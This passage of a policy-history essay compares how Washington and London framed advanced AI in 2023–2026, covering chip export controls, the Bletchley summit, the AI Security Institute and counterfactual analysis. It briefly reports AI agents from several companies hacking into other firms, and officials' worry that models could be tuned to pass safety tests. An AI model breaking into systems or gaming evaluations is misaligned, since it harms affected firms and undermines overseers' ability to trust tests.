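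| Who does the work | AI, cloud and data-centre companies | National laboratories, with companies as partners |
| Money | A large but unstated sum from Congress | None in the order itself; the department announced $320 million that December |
| Claim on private chips | First place in the queue | None |

An executive order cannot appropriate money, so Genesis depends on what Congress gives the department. Congress had already set aside $150 million in the budget law of July 2025 to prepare the department's scientific data for AI. That amount is useful for research but far too small to build a leading model.

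Genesis, which did not include work on AGI, fits the theory of bureaucratic politics well. The Energy Department treated AI as a job for its own laboratories and supercomputers, and promoted it by invoking the Manhattan Project, the most famous episode in the department's history.

### Why Congress did not pay

Timing was one obstacle. The Commission published its paragraph in November 2024, when negotiators had almost finished that year's defense bill. The National Security Commission on AI, by contrast, had made sure to provide draft legislation months ahead. By February 2025, Axios noted, Congress was busy with the budget.

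The companies' own plans were probably a bigger obstacle. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate alongside Trump, a plan to invest up to $500 billion of mostly private money in data centres. Companies that could raise such sums wanted permits and electricity, and a DX rating could have put their own orders behind the government's. The new administration also had little interest in the idea. Helberg joined the administration, but so did Ball, who helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan contained no AGI project.

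The lack of federal funding did little to slow American AI, because the companies built quickly without it. A national project might, however, have given the government more control over security, over who worked on the most capable systems and over who could use them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) pursued that aim by studying how to organise and protect such a programme. It claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. It also cites the Commission's recommendation, which gave official backing to an idea already discussed in Silicon Valley, as a sign of growing support for government involvement.

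In November 2025 all 12 members of the Commission approved the *2025 Report to Congress*. The technology proposals in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) do not repeat the call for an AGI project, although one of them is classified. The Commission instead proposed a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. It said it "presumes" that China is racing to build a code-breaking quantum computer and is probably hiding its best work, much as Kuiken had argued about AGI. It also suggested letting Chinese companies rent some advanced chips through the cloud, subject to identity checks, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that a short lead in AGI would be decisive.

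Luong's staff paper of March 2026 moved further from the premise of a race to AGI. She found that China was seeking leadership through wide adoption of AI rather than a single breakthrough, with factories and robots producing data that improves the next models. She left open whether Beijing preferred this approach or had adopted it because it lacked chips. Luong still described a contest that would shape the balance of power for decades, so her case for rivalry did not depend on AGI.

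The 2026 annual report made 30 recommendations. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), those on AI include security reviews of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses and a requirement that chip exporters certify that sales to China do not take manufacturing capacity America needs. The article's summary does not include an AGI project. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports that the Commission still saw a significant American lead in computing power, mainly because of export controls.

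New leadership does not explain the change, since by November 2026 the two men who had defended the AGI project were running the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Schriver as chair and Kuiken as his deputy. That August, 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters interview, quoted Kuiken as saying that the Commission's most important recommendation was a national strategy for data.

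## London in 2023: a different framing of the same technology

In 2023 Britain knew much the same things about advanced AI as the United States did, and some of its politicians also wanted a harder line on China. But its government presented the technology primarily as a shared threat. It funded a team to test AI models for extreme dangers and invited China to a summit on those dangers.

Britain's 2023 foreign policy review called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge", as Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) recounts. The year before, the heads of the British and American domestic security services had made an unprecedented joint appearance to warn about China's growing technical abilities. Britain had also banned Huawei from its 5G networks, and many people expected it to stay close to the American approach.

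### The Taskforce

In April 2023 the UK government committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, named for general-purpose systems such as the one behind ChatGPT. Ministers later told Parliament that its purpose was to help Britain adopt "the next generation of safe AI", so the money was at first partly industrial policy.

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, soon shifted the focus to the technology's dangers. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May 2023. After polite talk about the economy, he surprised them by asking why they had signed the statement on the risk of extinction, according to two people with knowledge of the meeting. The statement came out about a week after the meeting, so either Sunak knew of it early or the sources combined two conversations.

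All three executives agreed to give the Taskforce access to new models before release, which no other government had obtained, but nobody had settled what access meant. British officials asked for the model weights, and the companies refused. The officials then realized they could run their tests through a chat interface, and privately admitted that the request had been a mistake. They still worried that company staff might watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them, so the companies agreed not to keep logs. According to TIME, officials thought it more important to keep the companies friendly than to press them, because the arrangement relied on their goodwill.

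In June Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to run the Taskforce. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, and had the same freedom to act quickly as the team that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Earlier that year he had written in the Financial Times about the need to "slow down the race to God-like AI", as The Record reports. He had also predicted that it would probably take a catastrophe to wake governments up. The British government hired him within months, without a catastrophe, which weakens the idea that Congress failed to act on safety in 2023 because nothing terrible had happened yet.

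The Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had run Sunak's domestic private office. Computer Weekly reports that its first researchers came from DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as from the Center for AI Safety and two other groups that study how to keep AI under human control. Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, joined its advisory board. The government was therefore listening to people who feared the technology itself as well as to an intelligence chief. In September it renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its work on extreme risks.

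Kingdon's theory fits this rather well. The budget existed before Sunak became interested in catastrophic risk, and he applied it to the new problem. In Washington, the policy tool already available happened to be a restriction on China.

### Inviting China to Bletchley Park

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The new science department organised it with teams from Downing Street and the Foreign Office, according to RUSI's *How China and the UK are Seeking to Shape the Global AI*.

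James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed in September that China was welcome at the UK's AI summit. He argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding one of the leading countries in the field, as HuffPost UK's *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row* reports. His confirmation came while Parliament was in uproar over an alleged Chinese spy, who denied the accusation. Some Conservative members of Parliament wanted the government to label China a threat. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, accused the government of a stance that "smells of appeasement", according to The Independent.

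Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw China's invitation. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* quotes her letter, in which she wrote that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She added that the same concerns had counted against Huawei in 2020 and should have guided the guest list. She objected that China would not keep its word, but Sunak could have accepted that objection and still held a summit on catastrophic risk with allies alone. The row is good evidence that Britain had China hawks, but weaker evidence that they had a rival plan for AI.

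In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered a week before the summit, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement and said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but he told people not to lose sleep over it. He kept China's invitation to the summit, saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading powers.

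China attended the summit and signed the declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union, despite recent tensions with Washington. Two weeks before the summit, the Biden administration had tightened its chip controls. A day later, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that, according to Chatham House, opposed "unilateral coercive measures".

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They were particularly worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and called many of the risks "inherently international". This is an almost pure example of the shared-threat framing, and the United States signed it too. But Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit,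 told MPs the following week that the declaration created no formal obligations, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).

Clifford's evidence also shows the limits of the cooperation with China. Chinese officials took part in the general sessions and agreed to support a scientific report on AI risks, which Bengio would lead and which the organisers modelled loosely on the UN's climate panel. On the second day, Sunak held a separate meeting for "like-minded" governments only (the G7, Singapore, South Korea and Australia), where nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme dangers before release. Clifford said the organisers had always planned to leave China out of this, because the countries did not cooperate with it on security and because Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets. An MP,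 Aaron Bell, pointed out that the markets might not stay separate, and Chinese open-weight models did later spread among American companies.

Sunak also used the summit to turn the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and the government promised to keep its funding at the same level until the end of the decade. He did not offer a law, saying his government would not "rush to regulate" because nobody could write sensible rules for something they did not yet understand. Joe Biden's executive order of the same week went further on binding rules by requiring companies to report to the government.

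### The two capitals compared

| | London, 2023 | Washington, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owned the issue | Downing Street and a science department less than a year old | Several Senate committees for safety; the Commerce Department and the China committees for chips |
| Tools ready for use | £100 million and a taskforce with a flexible purpose | Chip export controls, in force since October 2022 |
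| Domestic AI and chip firms | An AI sector worth £5.8 billion; DeepMind, which Google owns; chip designers such as Arm, but no factory for advanced AI chips | Most of the leading laboratories, and Nvidia |
| Defence interests | The head of GCHQ advised the Taskforce | The Pentagon had run AI projects since 2017 and wanted $1.8 billion for AI research and development in 2024 |
| Executive's power over the legislature | The prime minister led a majority in the Commons and needed no new law for the Taskforce | Republicans held the House, and a licensing law would have needed 60 votes in the Senate |
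| Leading individuals | Rishi Sunak, Ian Hogarth, Matt Clifford | Chuck Schumer on safety, Jake Sullivan on chips |

The first two rows probably matter most. British critics of China could write to the prime minister, but Parliament had no committee on competition with China that could hold hearings on AI, and no British agency had spent the previous year restricting chips. That left the subject open to anyone who wanted it, and in 2023 Downing Street took it up. This supports the view that the framing of AI was still open wherever no established coalition had claimed it. Washington differed only in degree, though. Biden's government founded its own AI Safety Institute at the same time as Sunak's, but with about a tenth of the money, by TIME's estimate.

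Individuals seem to have mattered as well. Truss and Sunak belonged to the same party and led the same Parliament a year apart, but her letter leaves little doubt that she would not have invited China. It is unclear whether she would have held a safety summit at all. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* treats the event as very much Sunak's own, including his interview with Elon Musk afterwards. Schumer also gave AI a good deal of personal attention, but a Senate majority leader can't appoint an investor, lend him a trusted official and fund him within weeks, as a prime minister with a majority can.

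Britain also had no way to cut off China's chip supply, so under the rivalry framing it could do little except follow Washington. In October 2024 Chatham House and Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme, held discussions in London and Washington with more than 50 officials and experts. Aspen Digital's *Strategic Reorientation on A.I. Competition with China* reports that the London group saw Britain as a middle power that could not outcompete China in developing AI and was unlikely to make all its own chips. The group saw Britain's strengths as talent and the ability to bring countries together, and someone suggested that safety could be a "common cause" with Beijing. The Washington group discussed the argument that winning requires building the biggest and most capable models, as a form of deterrence. These discussions took place a year after Bletchley and under a Labour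 government, so they are better evidence of Britain's position than of Sunak's motives.

A focus on safety also suited British ambitions. Sunak said openly that leading the world in safe AI would attract jobs and investment. Britain couldn't win an AI race, so it had reason to prefer a subject on which it could host the discussion, much as American laboratories have reason to like talk of a race. These interests don't make Sunak insincere, but the British government was no more disinterested than the American one.

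All three explanations predict the same outcome for Britain, so this single case can't show which was decisive. No coalition there controlled the issue, the prime minister was unusually interested in it, and Britain had no power over the chip supply. A country with that power but no organised China coalition would be a better test. The Netherlands, home of ASML, comes closest, but it restricted its exports under American pressure, so its decision is weak evidence of what it would have done alone.

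### Paris and the change of name

Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch, according to TIME. It often did not publish its results, or reveal whether companies had acted on them.

On 11 February 2025, China signed a joint declaration at the AI summit in Paris, but Britain and the United States did not (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Vice President JD Vance had just told the delegates that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and Britain appeared to have moved to the American side.

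The government denied this. "This isn't about the US," a spokesperson said, according to BusinessCloud. The official reason was that the declaration did not do enough on global governance or on the "harder questions around national security". A minister repeated this almost word for word when answering a question in the House of Lords that July (Twycross, 2025). Law Gazette accepted the explanation and concluded that the two countries had refused for apparently opposite reasons, Britain because it found the text too weak and America because it disliked regulation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The stated reason is consistent with British policy since 2023, but it would also have been a convenient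 way to avoid isolating the new American administration.

Three days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy.

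The change went beyond the name. In 2023 Clifford had told MPs that he counted unacceptable bias as a safety risk, and the institute had shown the summit a model that gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reports that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also now work with the defence ministry's laboratory. AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) describes this partnership as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence. London had moved closer to Washington in its tone and choice of partners.

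But the British institute had not adopted the rivalry framing. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by Yaqi Li in China Focus, argues that "safety" implies a shared vulnerability while "security" implies an advantage to protect. That may describe American policy, but it fits the institute badly. A terrorist who designs a weapon with an AI model is equally dangerous whichever country built the model, and Kyle's examples were about criminals and attackers, not China getting ahead. The signatories at Bletchley had already singled out cyberattacks and biotechnology. The institute also kept working on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a fund for research on keeping advanced systems in line with human intentions.

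In 2026 the institute still tests leading models and still cannot stop a company from releasing one. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* finds that it is respected in both Washington and Brussels, and traces its partnership with the American government to Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing arrangement between five English-speaking countries. Five Eyes excludes China. China did attend the Bletchley summit, which the institute grew out of, but Sunak kept it out of the meeting on testing.

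## What survived the change from Biden to Trump

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 having promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI. The framing of AI as a rivalry with China should have faded if it had depended on Biden's officials, but survived even where Trump reversed Biden's policies if it rested on a coalition in both parties. Trump was an easier test of that coalition than a new president with no record on China would have been, because he had begun much of the campaign against Chinese technology himself in his first term.

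### What Trump reversed and what he kept

After Trump revoked Biden's order, American developers no longer had to report their largest training runs and safety tests to the government. Three days later he signed his own order, which made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy and gave his staff 180 days to write a plan for it.

In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He also warned other governments against cheap technology from authoritarian states, citing 5G equipment. Vance dropped the framing of AI as a shared threat, which the United States had endorsed at Bletchley Park, but kept the warning from the campaign against Huawei.

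The Diffusion Rule went next. In May 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same day, it warned companies that using Huawei's advanced AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. Trump was in the Gulf that week, announcing deals that would send large numbers of Nvidia chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In July he ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI packages, from chips to applications. Biden's officials had worried that chips sold abroad would end up in Chinese hands, but Trump's worried more that countries unable to buy American chips would buy Chinese ones.

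The administration's AI Action Plan came out the same month. Its introduction opened with "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and compared that race to the space race. The plan also included proposals that could have come from the Biden administration, such as using location checks to keep chips away from countries such as China and closing gaps in the controls on parts for chip-making machines. Biden's AI Safety Institute survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was to test leading models for national security risks under the plan.

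Investment policy is the clearest case of continuity. Biden had issued an executive order restricting American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI. In December 2025 Trump signed a defense authorization act that wrote those restrictions into statute and added supercomputing and hypersonic systems, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026).

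| Policy | When Biden left office | In early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the government on large training runs | Required | Not required |
| Export of closed model weights | Licence due to apply from May 2025 | No general rule, though the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
| Advanced AI chips for China | Applications normally refused | Case-by-case licences for chips up to Nvidia's H200 |
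| Advanced AI chips for other countries | Limits by country due to apply from May 2025 | No country limits, but many countries need licences, including five added in November 2026 |
| Chip-making equipment for China | Restricted | Mostly still restricted |
| American investment in Chinese AI and chips | Restricted by executive order | Restricted by statute, in more fields |

Trump also used the controls in bargaining. In September 2025 the bureau extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which would have closed an easy way around them. Two months later it suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with Beijing. Morrison Foerster still sees a clear trend towards wider controls since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts".

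Defence spending kept rising too. For fiscal year 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion and names China first among four adversaries. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the committee approved a policy bill of nearly $1.15 trillion by 44 votes to 12, with several Democrats in favour. This is good evidence that both parties still want a military build-up, but weak evidence about AI, because the Senate committee justifies the extra money mostly by citing shortages of munitions, ships and missile defences.

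The China argument also still helps pass domestic laws. On 3 December 2026 Trump signed a bill with sponsors from both parties to speed up permits for energy projects and data centres. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reports that he presented it as a way to compete with China, which he said had opened 11 nuclear plants in four years while America built one. The White House also promised cheaper electricity and construction jobs, so the law would have had a purpose without China.

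### DeepSeek and the lessons people drew from it

DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office, and people in Washington soon cited it to support opposite policies. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. David Sacks, then his chief AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump was right to revoke Biden's order, arguing that the order had held back American companies while Chinese companies had no such burden.

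In an essay published nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that the model made export controls on chips more important. He reasoned that when training becomes cheaper, laboratories put the savings into more capable models, so the laboratory with more chips stays ahead. He expected AI smarter than almost all people to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and thought the controls might decide whether China had it too. Senator Josh Hawley went further and introduced a bill to ban nearly all AI trade and research with China.

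In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls a failure that had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own technology. Yoshua Bengio told the Guardian that closer competition could lead laboratories to neglect safety.

Amodei, Huang and Bengio did not have to change position after R1. Amodei had argued for withholding chips from China three months earlier, Huang sold the chips, and Bengio had been warning senators about rogue AI since 2023. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's theory would predict this, since people tend to fit new evidence to their settled beliefs. R1 made all three sound more urgent and made China's laboratories harder to dismiss, but it could not settle what to do about chips, because that depended on what each of them thought America was trying to win.

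### Two meanings of winning

Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* reports that officials and executives at a September 2025 conference agreed that America had to win an AI race with China, but agreed on little else. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, measured winning by market share. Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, took a position between the two, accepting controls on the most advanced chips but wanting the rest of the world to build on American technology.

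Some people think winning means reaching AGI first. Amodei is the most prominent of them in industry, and Leopold Aschenbrenner and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission argued the same in 2024. Others, including Krishnan, Sacks, Huang and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, have argued that it means most of the world runs on American chips and models. The Action Plan takes this second view and predicts in its second sentence that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards.

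These goals conflict when a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia. If the goal is market share, the United States gains slightly, because Nvidia has made a sale that Huawei might have made. But someone who expects AGI soon would count the deal as a loss, because a Chinese laboratory has gained computing power that it could not legally have bought.

The White House officials who wanted to sell chips to gain market share also doubted that AGI was close. In August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users, Sacks wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. He observed that the leading models were close in capability and that no company was using its own AI to pull ahead. At about the same time, Krishnan dismissed imminent AGI as a distraction. Their argument for selling chips partly depends on this forecast. If one company began to pull ahead, who had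 the most chips would matter much more than whether customers were loyal to American hardware.

Many opponents of chip sales don't rely on AGI either. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, China hawks in both parties objected to the H200 decision because the chips might help China's military. Senator Ted Cruz told the Axios conference that the values of whoever won the AI race would dominate AI. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026), of the American Enterprise Institute, criticise Washington for protecting China's loopholes while claiming to want prosperity and victory in the AI race. The belief that America must beat China at AI therefore survived the change of president much better than the belief in a race to AGI did.

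### The split over chips

The hawks prevailed at first, and in April 2025 the administration went further than Biden by requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit just under the 2023 thresholds. Nvidia expected the decision to cost it up to $5.5 billion. Three months later Trump's officials changed their minds, and in August they agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell such chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

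That December Trump allowed sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The government's share rose to 25 per cent, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The H200 has a total processing performance of about 15,800 on the bureau's scale, more than six times that of the H20 and over three times the main 2023 threshold.

Nobody outside the government knew how many licences followed until 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of House Foreign Affairs, used a power in the export-control law to publish them. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The Commerce Department approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, between December 2025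 and May 2026. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. Both are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, though some approved buyers joined that list only after getting their licences. For comparison, Biden's Diffusion Rule would have let India import about 50,000 chips with the H200's performance score through 2027.

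None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later stopped its H200 shipments to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). At least a few reached China in between, since Reuters found that a blacklisted Chinese university with close military ties had bought H200s in October. The number approved is therefore a better measure of the administration's willingness to sell than of China's gain in computing power.

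The Commerce Department seems to have gone along with the sales. The Straits Times reports that the department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for them in early 2026. Nvidia then collected edits from Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly others, and its lawyer passed on the Chinese companies' views in a call with American agencies. This account comes from the House committee's summary of the lawyer's testimony. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the edits. The episode would better support Krasner's argument that presidents overrule their agencies if the export-control officials had resisted.

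By the autumn of 2026 the administration was tightening controls again. On 15 November the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule. If so, this fits poorly with the theory that agencies seek more authority, because other departments had to write a rule that expanded the bureau's powers. But the bureau may have had legal doubts. It had told companies that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to change the law.

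According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a licence if a data centre anywhere gives companies with headquarters or parents in China access to more than 12 million points of processing performance. About 760 H200s would reach that limit. The 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek reported training its V3 model would score about 32 million, so the rule covers training on that scale. It also covers chips already abroad, and gives data centres 90 days to obtain a licence to keep serving Chinese customers. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for an app, can qualify for an exemption.

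Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power. It attributes the loophole to the decision to shelve the Diffusion Rule, though Biden's 2023 rule had not restricted remote rental either. How much China loses will depend on enforcement, which starts in earnest when the 90-day period ends in February 2027.

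The same rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the new rule, it still promised to promote American technology around the world. The administration still wanted market share, but had decided that gaining it did not justify renting large clusters to Chinese laboratories.

### The chip bills in the defense act

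By July 2026, lawmakers were already trying to add the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act to the annual defense bill. Each had sponsors from both parties, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Chow (2026) reported China's protests in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. By November, all three were in the Senate's version of the defense bill. The White House added language on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act and commented on the Match Act, but did not endorse the bills.

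A scandal at Nvidia then weakened the bills' main opponent. Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that American officials were investigating for chip smuggling. The officials also suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its members. According to the Business Times, Republican leaders now predicted new limits, though most had said little about the H200 decision a year earlier.

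All three bills had cleared the negotiations largely intact when Tim Scott of the Senate Banking Committee gave his consent on 3 December. Eastland reports one concession to makers of chip-making equipment. An earlier text would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but now they could do so with American permission. As of 4 December the negotiators had not released the final defense bill, and neither chamber had voted on it.

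The AI Overwatch Act may change less than its supporters suggest. Eastland says it would bar Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a recent draft that would permanently ban the most advanced chips. Trump already says China should not have Blackwells. A ban starting with Blackwell would not cover the previous-generation H200, so the sales that had angered Congress could continue. It would still stop Trump from offering Blackwells to Beijing in a later deal. Earlier versions of the bill also let Congress block individual licences.

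### Talks, a voluntary accord and an election

The clearest exception to the rivalry with China in 2026 was the September agreement to hold regular talks on AI, which had precedents under Biden. His officials met Chinese counterparts in Geneva to discuss AI risks in May 2024, and that November he and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both presidents talked to China about shared dangers while restricting its chips. Under Trump, the Treasury did both in the same month, helping to write the remote-access rule while its secretary, Scott Bessent, called for the two governments to exchange methods for testing models.

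On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord. It came after AI agents from several companies hacked into other firms, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they act as their developers intend), and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee check that the controls work. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that companies are to keep their models from breaking into other systems.

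These promises concern the danger American models pose regardless of what China does, so the shared-threat framing had some influence even in an administration that came to office rejecting it. But the accord has no penalties and does not settle who will choose the auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", and Vance presented it as an alternative to regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Biden also began with voluntary promises, which seven companies made in July 2023, and added compulsory reporting three months later. Trump's accord says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but so far nobody has done so.

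The November elections could matter more. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. One of its three chairs is Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who asked the Select Committee's witnesses in 2025 about losing control of AGI. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting a bill to require developers to disclose and audit work in which AI systems help build their successors. These proposals would bind American companies and can be made without reference to China.

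None of this has weakened support for chip controls. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, backed the chip restrictions within days of the election. He has not ruled out a select committee on AI, which would give a committee other than the China committees responsibility for the subject for the first time. Some Democrats who expect to chair existing committees are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions.

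## Was the outcome bound to happen, or did it turn on particular people?

Support for chip controls has survived a change of president, a year of approved sales to China and an election in which Republicans lost both chambers. But the controls may still have begun because a few people happened to hold the right jobs, so this lasting support does not show that Washington was always going to treat advanced AI as a contest with China.

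### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that China posed a real threat and Washington responded to it. Beijing announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI, its army wants AI for war, and its best laboratories are only months behind American ones. One school of international relations, described by He and Heeks, sees rivalry between a dominant power and a rising one as the almost inevitable result of a shift in power. If this school is right, it hardly matters who advises the president. The best-known version of the theory is the "Thucydides trap" of Graham Allison, whose earlier work on the Cuban missile crisis had looked for causes inside governments. Critics say he chose the historical cases for the trap badly.

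The threat from Chinese AI need not involve AGI. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) fears that Chinese systems will spread the norms of a state that watches its citizens and suppresses dissent. Drexel works at the hawkish Hudson Institute, but he thinks neither the United States nor China is likely to gain a decisive lead.

Another explanation focuses on the institutions Washington had built to deal with China. They had treated telephone equipment, drones and a video app in much the same way, although these products raise quite different dangers. Lo's conference paper on biotechnology describes a similar pattern. On this view, any strategic technology that China was good at would have ended up with the same committees and licensing office, so the properties of AI explain little.

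The remaining explanation is that particular people and companies made a choice. The Cairo Review makes the bluntest case for this, claiming that former staff of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology drove Biden's export controls from inside the White House and the Commerce Department, and heavily influenced Jake Sullivan's thinking. The essay also recalls that Dario Amodei warned in 2017 that an AI race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2025 he was a staunch advocate of winning such a race. His reversal shows that someone who understood the dangers could take either side. But since the same person held both positions, his circumstances must explain part of the change, whether China's progress or his own company's interests.

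These explanations can all be true at once. China could have been the reason for a policy, the institutions could have provided the means to carry it out, and a few officials could have decided its date and details.

### Removing one cause at a time

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that there are two ways to check whether one event caused another when an experiment is impossible. One can look for similar real cases in which the cause was missing, or imagine the same case without it. Britain in 2023 is a real comparison, but only one, so much of the analysis has to rely on imagining the case without the cause. According to *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000), a review article in *World Politics*, arguments about what might have happened differ only in degree from ordinary historical arguments, since both depend on their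 assumptions, their logic and their fit with the evidence.

The basic test is to remove one cause and ask whether the outcome would still have happened. If so, the outcome may be overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Suppose two people drop lit matches in the same dry barn and it burns down. Either match alone would have burned the barn down, so the test would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. The test identifies causes that the outcome needed, but it can miss causes that would have been enough on their own.

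Counterfactual reasoning can also give a cause too much credit. Pascal joked that history would have gone differently if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, because Mark Antony might not have fallen for her. Even if he was right, it would be odd to call her nose a cause of the First World War. Fearon suggests that a real cause should make the particular outcome substantially more likely, not just come before it. Any official's absence in 2022 might have changed the wording of the chip rule, so the outcome to explain should be broader than the wording.

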